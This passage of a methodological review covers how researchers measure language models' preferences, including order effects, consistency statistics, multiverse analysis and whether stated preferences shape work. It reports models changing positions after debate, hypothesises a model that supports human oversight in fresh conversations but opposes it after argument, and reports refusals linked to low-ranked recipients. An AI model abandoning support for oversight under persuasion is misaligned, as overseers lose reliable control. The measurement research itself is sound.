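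Wang and Busemeyer derived this equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement. In that model, answering a question changes the state of mind that produces the next answer. The equality held within sampling error in five of their six datasets. But with about 440 people per order, the Clinton–Gore poll could not reliably have detected a difference smaller than about 5.5 points. In the sixth dataset, a poll about baseball players, the difference was 15 points. Gallup had given background information before each question in that poll, so more than the question order changed, and the model does not predict equality under those conditions.

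Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proved that a much simpler process also satisfies the equality. Suppose that a respondent repeats the previous answer with probability r and otherwise answers as if the question had come first. If the chances of a yes to A and B on their own are a and b, the chance of two different answers is

(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

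Swapping a and b leaves this formula unchanged, so the equality always holds. The library example uses r = 0.2. Support for the pitch rises from 60% to 64% when it comes second, and support for the library falls from 80% to 76%. The answers differ 35.2% of the time in both orders. A language model that satisfies the equality could be following the quantum model, sometimes repeating its first answer, or doing something else. A violation rules out the standard quantum model and this symmetrical form of repetition, but doesn't show what the language model is doing instead.

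### Probabilities close to 0 or 1

Kang then tested the equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose coupling reversed with the system prompt. The pilot had 18 pairs of questions: ten from old surveys, three variants of those with the names changed, and five new ones. Kang read the token probabilities for the first answer, inserted each of the two possible answers in turn, and read the probabilities for the second. Multiplying these by the probability of the inserted answer gives the probability of every pair of answers without sampling.

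In 17 of the 18 pairs, most readings gave one answer a probability above 99%. Kang calls such pairs saturated. When a prompt told the model to answer as a survey respondent, seven of the eight pairs tested were still saturated.

Changing the question order often completely reversed this model's answers, whereas the shifts in the Gallup poll were 7 or 8 percentage points. In one pair, moving a question from first to second changed the probability of a yes by 99 points. In another, reversing the order changed the probability of a yes to each question by 39 points, but the model always gave both questions the same answer in either order, so the equality held exactly.

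The results also depended on which letter stood for which answer. In four of the 13 pairs with lettered options, swapping A and B changed whether the equality held. In one pair, the difference in disagreement between the two orders was −0.56 with one assignment of letters and +0.92 with the other, so their average of 0.18 is not close to either value.

These results give reason not to treat token probabilities as a survey distribution. When 68% of Americans call Gore honest, the figure reflects disagreement among Americans, whereas a probability of 99.9% describes one model's answer to one prompt. Drawing 1,000 samples from it produces near-identical answers, not a population. Averaging over the two assignments of letters can also produce a false 50–50 split, as averaging over option orders can. Kang recommends checking how spread out the probabilities are before interpreting them, and reporting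 the results for each assignment of letters.

The pilot covered only one small model, with written reasoning switched off, so it does not show how common saturation is. Jang and colleagues also found near-constant answers on more than half of their survey items, which suggests that the problem is not confined to this model. Differences between saturated probabilities, such as 99.9% and 99.99%, can still be systematic, even though they would almost never change a reply. In Armstrong's study, the similarity of two questions' internal directions predicted their coupling better when the model was at least 99% sure of its answer than when it was less sure.

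### Priming by unrelated text

To measure priming, a researcher needs text that gives the model no reason to change its answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) chose 30 short stories and 30 images with pleasant, neutral or unpleasant content that had no moral relevance, such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They put each story before moral dilemmas, linking story and dilemma with the word "Later". GPT-4.1 and three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters then chose between two actions, presented in both orders.

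Unpleasant stories generally made models less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule. Compared with no story, the largest drop was in Llama-3.2-3B, by over 30 percentage points on average in dilemmas with a clearly better option. However, pleasant and neutral stories also lowered that model's rate of choosing this action. Compared with neutral stories, the largest average drop in any model was a little over 10 points. Much of the drop therefore came from including any story, so comparing unpleasant stories only with no story would overstate the effect of their mood.

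Shaw and colleagues also had the models judge other people's behaviour. In Qwen3-4B, unpleasant stories raised the probability of "It's wrong" by over 15 points compared with neutral ones. The stories had no significant effect on either set of GPT-4.1's judgments, although unpleasant ones did affect its choices in the clearer dilemmas. Priming may therefore matter less in larger models, but testing one large model is not enough to establish this. The study tested moral choices and judgments, so the effect on other preferences, such as between a library and a pitch, could be larger or smaller.

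### Longer conversations

*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) reported that conversations on unrelated topics significantly shifted every personal and cultural value it measured. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), Kovač, Portelas and colleagues extended this work to 21 models, all now old. They had each model chat briefly with a copy of itself about grammar, chess, history, a poem or a joke, then gave it a 40-item questionnaire about values such as tradition, security and achievement.

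The correlation between a model's rankings of ten values across topics was 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the most stable model. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, it was 0.17 before chat training and 0.47 after. Chance also lowers these correlations, because even two conversations about the same topic, such as chess, would differ. To isolate the effect of topic, a study should therefore include several conversations on each one.

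Debate has larger effects. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests, had them debate another model, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model used a set persuasion technique, such as presenting facts, GPT-5's rate reached 72.7%.

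The researchers selected safety requests on which models disagreed, so these rates probably overstate how easily typical preferences change. The paper's main results also don't include how often answers change when a question is asked twice with nothing in between, which would show how many changes are due to chance. A change of position after a debate doesn't necessarily show instability, because the model may have found the arguments convincing or deferred to the other speaker, much as models accommodated askers who stated their politics.

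Reading had smaller effects. After reading up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, models changed 6.7% to 27.2% of their answers to political questions, generally towards the text's political side. After web research on the same subjects, they changed 1.7% to 10.8% of their answers. Geng and colleagues note that the research software often kept only short excerpts and summaries, so less political text reached the model.

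They also blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, but this did not consistently reduce the shifts. They conclude that the overall framing of the text matters more than specific information. This is plausible, but a long political book contains thousands of sentences, and those that remain can still make its position obvious.

### What each design estimates

Researchers must decide what the model sees before each question. This choice determines what they are measuring and how noisy the measurements are.

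| Design | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation for each question | The answer with no earlier questions or answers | May not predict answers later in a conversation |
| New random order in each run | The average answer across positions in the questionnaire | Says little about which earlier question caused a shift |
| Every order equally often | The same average, plus the effect of each order | Impractical beyond a few questions |
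| Realistic histories | The answer in a stated kind of use | Depends on which conversations the researcher samples |

The library example gives estimates of three different quantities: support for the pitch in a new conversation (60%), support after the library question (64%), and support when the researcher alternates the two orders (62%).

With a fixed order, each question always follows the same earlier questions, so more repeats cannot remove their effect. Drawing a new random order for each run turns this systematic error into variation that averages out. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) tested this with 1,141 simulated people, each answering 36 questions about media use in one call to Gemini. The average error against a real survey fell from 16.8 percentage points with a fixed order to 14.8 with random orders. Results for some individual questions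 shifted by about as much as that average error, but the main biases kept their direction. A fixed order may therefore be adequate for an overall conclusion but misleading for a single question.

Full counterbalancing requires six orders for three questions, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. A smaller set of orders can balance the most important features. With four questions, the orders 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2 put every question in every position once, and every question directly after every other question once. This design does not balance longer sequences, and reversing the options within each question is a separate step.

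Kovač and colleagues kept a realistic conversation history but stopped questionnaire items from affecting each other. They copied the conversation once for each item and asked one item in each copy. Forty items asked after one conversation still provide only one sample of a conversation, so a researcher who wants to generalise across conversations needs many of them.

### When to start a new conversation

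When a researcher wants to know how a model compares the options themselves, asking each question in a new conversation keeps earlier answers from affecting later ones. This is especially important for claims about coherence. If a conversation already contains a model's choices of a horse over a kayak and a kayak over a mug, the model can pick the horse over the mug because that answer is consistent with the earlier two. Its answers will then fit a single utility scale even if it would have picked the mug in a new conversation. Some chat products carry memories from one conversation to the next, so the researcher has to exclude those too.

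A study of a person's answers as a whole can't reset the context between questions without losing what it is meant to measure. Real people's answers to related questions are correlated, but predicting each answer from its own prompt prevents a simulated person's later answers from depending on earlier ones (*SCBO*, 2026). *QSTN* (2025) compared single questions, a running conversation and a whole questionnaire in one prompt, using 10.8 million answers from simulated survey respondents. The format substantially changed how well the answers of whole groups matched those of real people, but hardly affected accuracy for individuals. The paper recommends putting the whole questionnaire in one prompt to save computing time, but this is a weaker reason in a preference study, where the answers need to be independent.

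Resetting the conversation is also wrong for studying how an assistant behaves after hours of work, or whether it keeps to a position under argument. If a model supports human oversight in every new conversation but opposes it after a long debate, results from new conversations don't describe how it behaves after the debate. A researcher can measure the change by asking the same question in a new conversation, after a neutral conversation of equal length, and after the debate. Comparing the first two results shows the effect of having any history, and comparing the last two shows what the debate added.

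## What do consistency measures show, and what do they hide?

A study that asks the same questions in a new conversation and after a debate produces two sets of answers. Researchers usually summarise how similar the two sets are in a single number. The table lists the common measures and the average value each would take if every choice were a coin flip.

| Measure | Question it answers | Formula | Value for coin flips |
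|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement | How often do two replies to the same prompt match? | p² + (1 − p)² | 50% |
| Flip rate | How often does the choice change between two conditions? | changed choices / all choices | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | How much do two sets of answers agree beyond chance? | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0 |
| Spearman's ρ | How far do options move between two rankings? | 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) | 0 |
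| Kendall's τ | How many pairs keep their order between two rankings? | (pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) / all pairs | 0 |
| Kendall's W | How similar are several rankings? | 12S / (m²(n³ − n)) | 1/m |
| Intransitive triples | How often do three choices form a cycle? | cycles / all triples | 25% |
| Held-out accuracy | How often do fitted utilities predict the winner of an unused pair? | correct predictions / all predictions | 50% |

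Here p is the probability of picking one of two options, n is the number of options, d is the difference between an option's two ranks, and m is the number of rankings. S is the sum of the squared differences between each option's rank total and the average rank total.

### Agreement on single choices

If a model picks the library 70% of the time, two replies to the same prompt will match only 58% of the time. A researcher who collects one reply under each of two templates should therefore expect a flip rate of 42% even if the template has no effect. To interpret a flip rate, she also needs to know the rate for exact repeats of the same prompt.

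Correlations between templates should also be compared with correlations between re-runs. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* fitted utilities to a model's choices between tasks, and the utilities from three re-runs correlated at 0.94 with the originals. In that study, a correlation of 0.94 between two templates would be no evidence that wording matters.

Kappa corrects for a different problem, a habit of giving one answer. Suppose a model answers "A" to 95 of 100 questions under each of two wordings. If the exceptions fell at random, about 90.5% of the answers would still match. If 94% match, kappa is only (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.37. But the model may have had a good reason to answer "A" 95 times, in which case the low kappa shows only that the questions produced little variation in its answers.

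### Fifty changed ranks and a correlation of 0.998

Take a ranking of 50 options and swap first with second, third with fourth, and so on. All 50 options change rank. Each moves by one place, so Σd² is 50, and Spearman's correlation is

1 − (6 × 50)/(50 × 2,499) = 0.998

Kendall's τ is a little lower at 0.96, because 25 of the 1,225 pairs have reversed. Both numbers accurately describe the overall order, but the model has a new favourite and has reversed its choice in 25 of the 49 pairs of neighbouring options. Similarly, Trhlik and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.96 across deployment contexts, although most outcomes changed rank.

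Rank measures can also make small differences look large. In a side experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write texts in five contexts, scored the texts for emotions and personality traits, and ranked the models on each trait. Kendall's W across the contexts averaged 0.66. This is weaker agreement than it may seem, because five unrelated rankings would give 0.2 on average, and 0.66 corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of only 0.58. Yet the median difference from the baseline was only 0.3 percentage points, and the models' scores were so close together that small shifts changed their order.

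### Cycles and near-cycles

Three pairwise choices have eight possible outcomes, only two of which are cycles, so coin flips produce cycles in 25% of triples. This rate also depends on which triples a study counts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested language models as judges of other models' answers, treats a triple as untestable if one answer has already beaten both others, since no cycle is then possible. If a study drops every triple whose first two choices rule out a cycle, coin flips produce cycles in 50% of the rest. The judges' cycle rates in *LFQA-HP-1M* ranged from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

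Counting cycles misses some irregularities. Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 55% of the time. There is no cycle, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the first two rates that A will beat C 99% of the time. The choices also violate *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires the rate for A over C to be at least as high as each of the other two rates. Chawla and colleagues used the average shortfall from this requirement in their test of whether one ordering could explain models' choices.

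Violations also occurred on factual questions, such as which of two American cities has more people. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, 13.8% of triples that included Denver violated the condition, compared with 5.7% overall. An inconsistency can therefore come from confusion about one option, which an overall rate doesn't show.

### Easy comparisons

Almost any model will prefer saving a life to receiving ten dollars under every template. Pairs like this raise every measure of overall agreement. Suppose 50 options fall into five groups of ten, from saving many lives down to losing money. A model always prefers the option from the better group, but chooses at random when both come from the same group. Of the 1,225 pairs, 1,000 are between groups and 225 are within them. Two runs will agree on all the between-group pairs and about half the within-group pairs, or about 91% overall. Held-out accuracy will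 also be about 91%, even though the model has no preferences within any group.

The correlation between rankings can also hide changes within groups. If a new template reversed the order within every group, Spearman's correlation across all 50 options would still be 0.92, even though the correlation within each group would be −1. The generalizability coefficient has the same weakness, because adding very good and very bad options increases the variance between options.

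A high correlation between repeated ratings can also partly reflect differences between categories of task. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two ratings of the same task had an average correlation of 0.88. But the category of the task explained 68% of the variance in ratings, with coding tasks generally rated high and repetitive ones low. If ratings depended only on the category, plus fresh noise each time, their correlation would be about 0.68.

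Researchers should therefore report consistency within each domain. In Trhlik and colleagues' data, the average correlation between contexts was 0.88 for outcomes about human lives, but for Qwen the correlation between the two least similar contexts fell to 0.42. Some of this drop is probably noise, because options within a domain have closer utilities, so chance reorders them more easily. Researchers could estimate how much is noise by correlating re-runs within the same domain.

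Even a single domain can contain easy comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities separately for four domains. Held-out accuracy averaged 94.4%, which breaks down as follows.

| Domain | Example of an option | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Religions | 1,000 Buddhists saved | 98.6% |
| Animals | 60 giraffes saved | 93.7% |
| Countries | 60 people from Kenya saved | 93.4% |
| Policies | Expand the child tax credit | 92.1% |

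In the religion domain, every model's three highest-ranked options each saved 1,000 people, and its three lowest-ranked each saved one. Much of the 98.6% therefore reflects a preference for saving more people, and is weak evidence of how the models compare religions. Options that save equal numbers of people would test that better. The policy options don't involve numbers of people, so the 92.1% is stronger evidence of coherence, although some of those choices may also have been easy.

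### When amounts of money don't add up

Numerical answers allow a stricter test than choices, because the amounts have to add up. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) applied such a test to six models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. The models read a short description of a person's priorities, such as keeping the fare low, and estimated what that person would pay for flights, apartments or hotel rooms. The study therefore doesn't measure the models' own preferences, but its method could be used to measure them.

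One kind of question asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other showed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. Suppose a model answers that the traveller would pay up to $300 for flight X, which costs $250, and up to $380 for flight Y, which costs $350. Buying X would leave the traveller $50 better off and buying Y $30, so Y would have to be $20 cheaper to make the traveller indifferent. If the model instead answers that Y could cost $15 more, its answers to the first kind of question imply that the traveller would choose X, while its answer to the second implies Y.

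Ford and colleagues gave every item its own dollar value, without restricting how the values related to the items' features. They found the values that best reproduced the model's average answers to all the questions, then measured the typical remaining error. Some error is inevitable with only 15 replies per question. To find out how much, they simulated 2,000 data sets in which the fitted values were exactly right and the replies varied as much as the real ones. They refitted the values to each data set and counted how often the simulated error was as large as the real one.

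The test covered nine combinations of domain and description. Five models failed on all nine, and Qwen failed on four. The table shows the average error as a share of the listed prices. The last column gives the number of cases, out of 48, where the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 6 |
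| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 |

Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest errors for hotels and flights, probably because its replies varied more, which makes inconsistency harder to prove and adds to the measured error. The number of failed tests is therefore a poor guide to how inconsistent a model is.

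The hotel errors are four to nine times as large as the flight errors. One reason is that the researchers fitted only three values to 23 hotel questions, but 19 values to 38 flight questions, so the hotel fit could absorb less of the error. If the errors had no pattern, this difference would make the hotel errors only about 1.3 times as large. The hotel questions were also stranger because they combined every rating with every price, including a half-star room at $1,000 a night.

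Breaking a comparison into small steps also caused errors. In a test with four such comparisons, the sum of the answers for 16 steps differed from the direct answer by an average of 10.5% to 36.2% of the price, depending on the model. With two steps, the difference was 0.5% to 8.3%.

The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at every price, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues also have no human data, and people give inconsistent valuations too. The results show that a model's answers to one kind of question can't simply replace its answers to the other.

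### Consistent, stable and effective preferences

A preference is consistent if the model's choices do not contradict each other under one set of conditions. It is context-stable if it stays the same when the template, persona or task changes. It is behaviourally effective if it changes what the model does when the model is not being asked to choose.

High held-out accuracy is evidence that a model's preferences are consistent, but not that they are context-stable or affect its other work. A model might reliably pick a library over a football pitch without a persona, and the pitch when playing a football coach. It is consistent in both conditions, but its preference isn't context-stable. Another model might pick the library in every context and still write equally good funding appeals for both projects, so its preference would be stable but have no effect on that work.

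Zhou and Ackerman used a writing competition to test whether preferences affect behaviour. They offered each model outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of its own ranking. Three judge models compared 8,400 pairs of texts and called 54% of them ties. The preferred outcome won 51.2% of the remaining comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage for it.

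The appeal to try harder, with its 76.8% share, gave a significant advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. The study can therefore rule out an average incentive effect larger than about a seventh of that appeal's effect. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

The models did respond to some consequences. When success would fund something harmful, such as research into bioweapons, their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated outcome, even after the researchers removed refusals. There was also a hint of an effect in the main experiment, where the text for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps. In *do llms have desires*, a blog post about the study, Ackerman attributes this to policies and suggests that the models did worse work for policies they ranked low.

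### Does the gap mean that models have no preferences?

Ackerman argues that we should assume by default that the models have no desires, but adds that the results don't prove this. Some readers of the post objected that the models might already have been doing their best work. The texts improved when the models were urged to try harder, which rules this out. Another objection was that the models could tell the scenario was fake. Ackerman replies that they responded to harmful outcomes in the same scenario and rarely expressed suspicion in their reasoning. This reply is only partly convincing, because a model trained to avoid harmful topics might do so even in a scenario it considers fictional.

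A third, stronger objection is that developers train models to do good work whatever its purpose, which could stop a model's preferences from affecting the quality of its work. A surgeon can like some patients and dislike others, yet operate equally well on all of them. All the models in the study were trained this way, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that has no preference from one whose training keeps its preference from affecting its work.

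Preferences may also affect other kinds of behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured how five frontier models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, the models advised users which of two recipients to support. The ranking implied by this advice correlated with the first at 0.94 to 0.98, but "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, so the refusals are more informative. All five models refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. This doesn't prove that the preferences caused the refusals, because controversy about a recipient could cause both.

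When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point, and one tended to be less accurate for them. Longer tasks, which used only ten recipients per model, showed no detectable effect. Like Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found little sign that preferences affect the quality of work, and they suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress such effects.

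Nahum and colleagues found that when models had to pick one of two tasks and then do it, they tended to pick the one they had rated as more motivating in a separate conversation. The models' ratings before a task also correlated with the judged quality of their work, at 0.33. Ackerman points out that such a rating may be the model's prediction of how well it will do, in which case easy tasks would get both higher ratings and better results. The competition experiment, by contrast, kept the task the same and changed only the outcome.

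Elicited preferences may not predict a model's behaviour, even when that behaviour is itself a choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences from standard one-off economic questions with those inferred from models' decisions in strategic games. In the questions, the models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment than they did in the games. Someone who wants to predict how a model will bargain should therefore measure its preferences in bargaining tasks.

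## Would the finding survive other reasonable analysis choices?

After collecting the model's replies, a researcher must decide how to analyse them, including what to do with refusals and whether to keep pairs where the answer depends on the order of the options. If several choices are defensible, she may drift towards the ones that give the clearest finding. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn named this problem "researcher degrees of freedom" in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) and warned that it can make almost anything look statistically significant.

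In a *multiverse analysis*, a researcher runs every reasonable combination of analysis choices and reports all the results. Steegen and colleagues described the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). In *Specification Curve Analysis* (2020), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson added a standard plot and a significance test for the whole set of results. They used their method to test a claim that hurricanes with female names cause more damage, and the results did not support it.

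### How to build and read the curve

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step method in which the researcher lists her analysis decisions, finds defensible alternatives to each, removes combinations that make no sense, and runs the remaining combinations, called specifications. A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks under each one to show which options produced it. If the marks for one option cluster at one end, that choice has a large effect.

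One of their reanalyses tested whether children who are similarly helpful are more likely to be friends. Only 47 of 324 specifications supported the link. Of these, 41 measured similarity by the absolute difference between two children's scores, as the original study did, and the other six used the squared difference. The finding therefore depended heavily on how the researchers measured similarity.

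Preference studies involve some choices that social scientists rarely face.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Refusals and unreadable answers | Drop them, count them as ties, or ask again |
| Source of the answer | Token probabilities, a reply restricted to valid options, or free text |
| Reasoning | Allowed or not |
| Pairs whose answer depends on option order | Average the two orders, or exclude the pair |
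| Utility model | Bradley–Terry, or Thurstone with equal or separate variances |
| Rating scales | Average or most common answer, with or without a correction for a habit of giving high numbers |
| Items | The full list, or a list without doubtful items |
| Model version | One dated version, or several |

Changing the reasoning setting or the model version requires new model calls. Researchers can test most other choices by reanalysing saved replies.

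Refusals are rarely random, so dropping them changes the mix of models and questions. In Hung's study, Claude refused 18% of the scored questions, while GPT refused none. Questions that asked for an exchange rate got usable answers 72% of the time, compared with 92% for those that described penalties in words. Software can also misread refusals. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, GPT-5 sometimes declined to rate a norm for a particular society but offered a general estimate. The study excluded these estimates because they weren't specific to the society in question.

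The effects of other choices are harder to separate. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses the question from *Utility Engineering* with and without reasoning. The version with reasoning also asks for a different answer format, so either change could affect the model's choice.

### Twenty-four versions of one claim

Suppose a researcher tests whether a model values a library above a football pitch. She describes 100 invented towns and asks the model which project each should fund, once with each option listed first. For each town, the model picks the library both times, picks the pitch both times, changes its choice with the order, or refuses both times. She runs the study once with the model answering immediately and once with it reasoning first. When the model refuses, she asks again and insists on a choice. Twenty descriptions mention a school, which might hint at the library, so she also analyses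 the other 80 towns alone.

| Answers | Towns | Library | Pitch | Order decides | Refused | Refusals that become "library" when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | All 100 | 48 | 24 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Immediate | 80 | 34 | 22 | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| With reasoning | All 100 | 34 | 20 | 6 | 40 | 12 |
| With reasoning | 80 | 24 | 18 | 5 | 33 | 9 |

She can treat refusals in three ways, keep or exclude the towns where the order of the projects decides the answer, and use either of two reasoning settings and either of two sets of towns. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. If she keeps a town where the order decides, it counts as half a vote for each project. With these towns kept, immediate answers, all the towns and no refusals, the library's share is (48 + 9)/90 = 63.3%. The next table shows the share under every specification, and its "keep" and "exclude" labels refer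 to the towns where the order decides.

| Answers and towns | Drop refusals, keep | Drop refusals, exclude | Count as ties, keep | Count as ties, exclude | Ask again, keep | Ask again, exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, all | 63.3% | 66.7% | 62.0% | 64.6% | 60.0% | 62.2% |
| Immediate, 80 | 58.5% | 60.7% | 57.5% | 59.2% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning, all | 61.7% | 63.0% | 57.0% | 57.4% | 49.0% | 48.9% |
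| Reasoning, 80 | 56.4% | 57.1% | 53.8% | 54.0% | 44.4% | 44.0% |

The 24 estimates range from 44.0% to 66.7%, with a median of 57.5%, and the library leads in 20 of them. Excluding the towns where order determines the choice raises the library's share by an average of only 1.3 points. Excluding the towns with schools lowers it by 5.0 points, allowing reasoning lowers it by 6.5, and asking again after a refusal instead of dropping the refusal lowers it by 8.6.

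All four specifications that favour the pitch combine reasoning with asking again. If the researcher had started from 63.3% and changed one choice at a time, the library's share would never have fallen below 58.5%, and she would have missed the reversal. With reasoning, the model refuses to choose for 40 towns, and it picks the pitch for 28 of them when she asks again. The library therefore leads only if those 40 towns are left out.

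The 24 results are not independent, because they all use the same towns. Luck that favours the library in one result will favour it in most, so the results can't be treated like 24 tosses of a fair coin, which would land heads at least 20 times in less than 1 in 1,000 attempts. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports 27 versions of a correlation about how models behave in debates, all of them positive, but from only nine models.

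To test the whole curve, the researcher needs to know what it would look like if the model favoured neither project. She tosses a coin for each town and, if it lands heads, swaps "library" and "pitch" in all of that town's results. She then recalculates the 24 shares and records their median. She does this 5,000 times. If 300 of the shuffled medians are at least as far from 50% as the real one, the p-value is 0.06, and the agreement of 20 specifications would be fairly weak evidence of a preference.

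### Evidence from preference studies

No one appears to have published a full multiverse analysis of a language model's own preferences. The closest is *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which had 20 models choose between two legitimate actions in 224 everyday scenarios and scored the choices on two scales, one from sacred to secular and one from obedient to emancipative. It then ranked the models separately for each topic and each role, such as adviser or judge of someone else's behaviour, and measured how well the rankings agreed.

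The researchers ran 48 analyses that varied how they handled refusals and a duplicated scenario, and how they averaged. Kendall's W changed by less than 0.03 for any one result. This is weak evidence of robustness, because less than 2% of the English replies were unusable and the other choices were minor. Every analysis used the same wording and option order. A word-based check could identify the secular or emancipative action in 141 scenarios, and that action was listed second in 129 of them. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look secular and emancipative. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but the researchers no longer have records of its size or of the models it used.

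One choice outside those 48 analyses, whether to treat every reply as independent, did change a conclusion. Didenko and colleagues compared English with Russian in 11 models on both scales, making 22 comparisons. After correction for multiple tests, 11 differences were significant when they treated every reply as independent, but none were when they treated each scenario as one observation. The second analysis is better because repeated replies to a scenario were nearly identical and added little information.

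How researchers treat neutral answers can matter much more. *Mind the Gap* compared how models rank 16 values in the abstract with the ranking implied by their choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both the abstract questions and the dilemmas forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers dropped those answers. When neutral answers were possible in both, the correlation was near zero or negative for many models. This may partly be noise, since some models gave few non-neutral answers from which to rank the values.

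The same decision affected the broader claim that more capable models act more consistently on the values they state. Across 16 models, the rank correlation between capability and consistency was −0.20 when both parts forced a choice, 0.58 when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, and −0.04 when both parts allowed them. Only the 0.58 correlation was significant, so a study that used only that design would have reported a pattern that the other two designs do not support.

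Hung recalculated the share of models' distinctive preferences that depends on the instrument in 13 ways, such as leaving out one model or changing a scoring rule. The share stayed between 78% and 93%, far above any value from the simulated studies with no instrument effect. This is good evidence that no single choice produced the finding. But each recalculation changed only one thing, so together they could miss a combination of choices that matters, as in the town example.

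Trhlik and colleagues released the language models' choices, the fitted utilities, the reasoning traces and their code. Another team could use these to run a fuller analysis that varies the scoring and the utility model, without querying the language models again.

### Evidence from simulated surveys and annotation

Larger studies of analysis choices have used models to imitate people or label text. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open models predict how individual Americans and Germans had answered political surveys. They tested eight ways of getting a multiple-choice answer and collected 32 million answers. Some methods read token probabilities, some restricted the reply to valid options, and others let the model write freely and then classify its own text.

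On the three surveys about voting, restricting the reply to valid options raised the accuracy score by 0.15 to 0.24 (on a 0-to-1 scale) compared with reading the first token's probabilities. Having the model reason did not consistently help. Preference researchers can't choose a method by its accuracy, because they have no separate record of a model's preferences to check its answers against.

Ahnert and colleagues also reversed the options and replaced their text with letters, then measured the agreement between a model's answers, corrected for chance. For the largest models, agreement was 0.74 with restricted replies but only 0.27 with first-token probabilities. A researcher who uses these probabilities should therefore check that the results match the answers the model writes.

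*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied annotation, in which a model labels texts and researchers use the labels to test a hypothesis. The team tested 2,361 hypotheses, one of which was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They used labels from 18 models and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Averaged over reasonable prompts and settings, even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses.

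A dishonest researcher could reach false conclusions much more often by choosing the model and prompt after seeing the results. For 94% of hypotheses with no real effect, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination of model and prompt that gave a false positive. For 68% of real effects, at least one combination gave a significant result in the wrong direction. Preference researchers have similar freedom, but these error rates don't apply to their work, because preferences have no equivalent of the human labels.

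The largest multiverse analysis by Linde and colleagues also concerns annotation. The original study found that politicians from left-leaning German parties more often express communion, or concern for others. The reanalysis covered 960 combinations of classification method, training data, prompt, sentence sample and statistical model. Most estimates pointed in the original direction, but when the researchers sampled equal numbers of sentences from each party, most of the intervals included zero. That sample had only 2,100 sentences, compared with 5,000 or 15,000 in the others, so wider intervals were to be expected.

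The reanalysis also revealed failures that published studies rarely report. One language model, Teuken, failed to classify more than half of the sentences in every specification that used it. Failure rates differed between parties, so dropping the failures could create or hide the difference under study. Refusals can do the same in a preference study if a model declines to compare some options more often than others.

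### Which analyses belong in the grid?

A specification curve gives every analysis equal space, but some analyses are better than others. Linde and colleagues adopt a distinction from Del Giudice and Gangestad's *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021). The researcher should put equivalent options in the same grid, drop options that are clearly worse, and report options separately if she can't tell which is better. For example, keeping a duplicated scenario is nearly equivalent to removing it, but treating 30 near-identical replies as independent is clearly worse.

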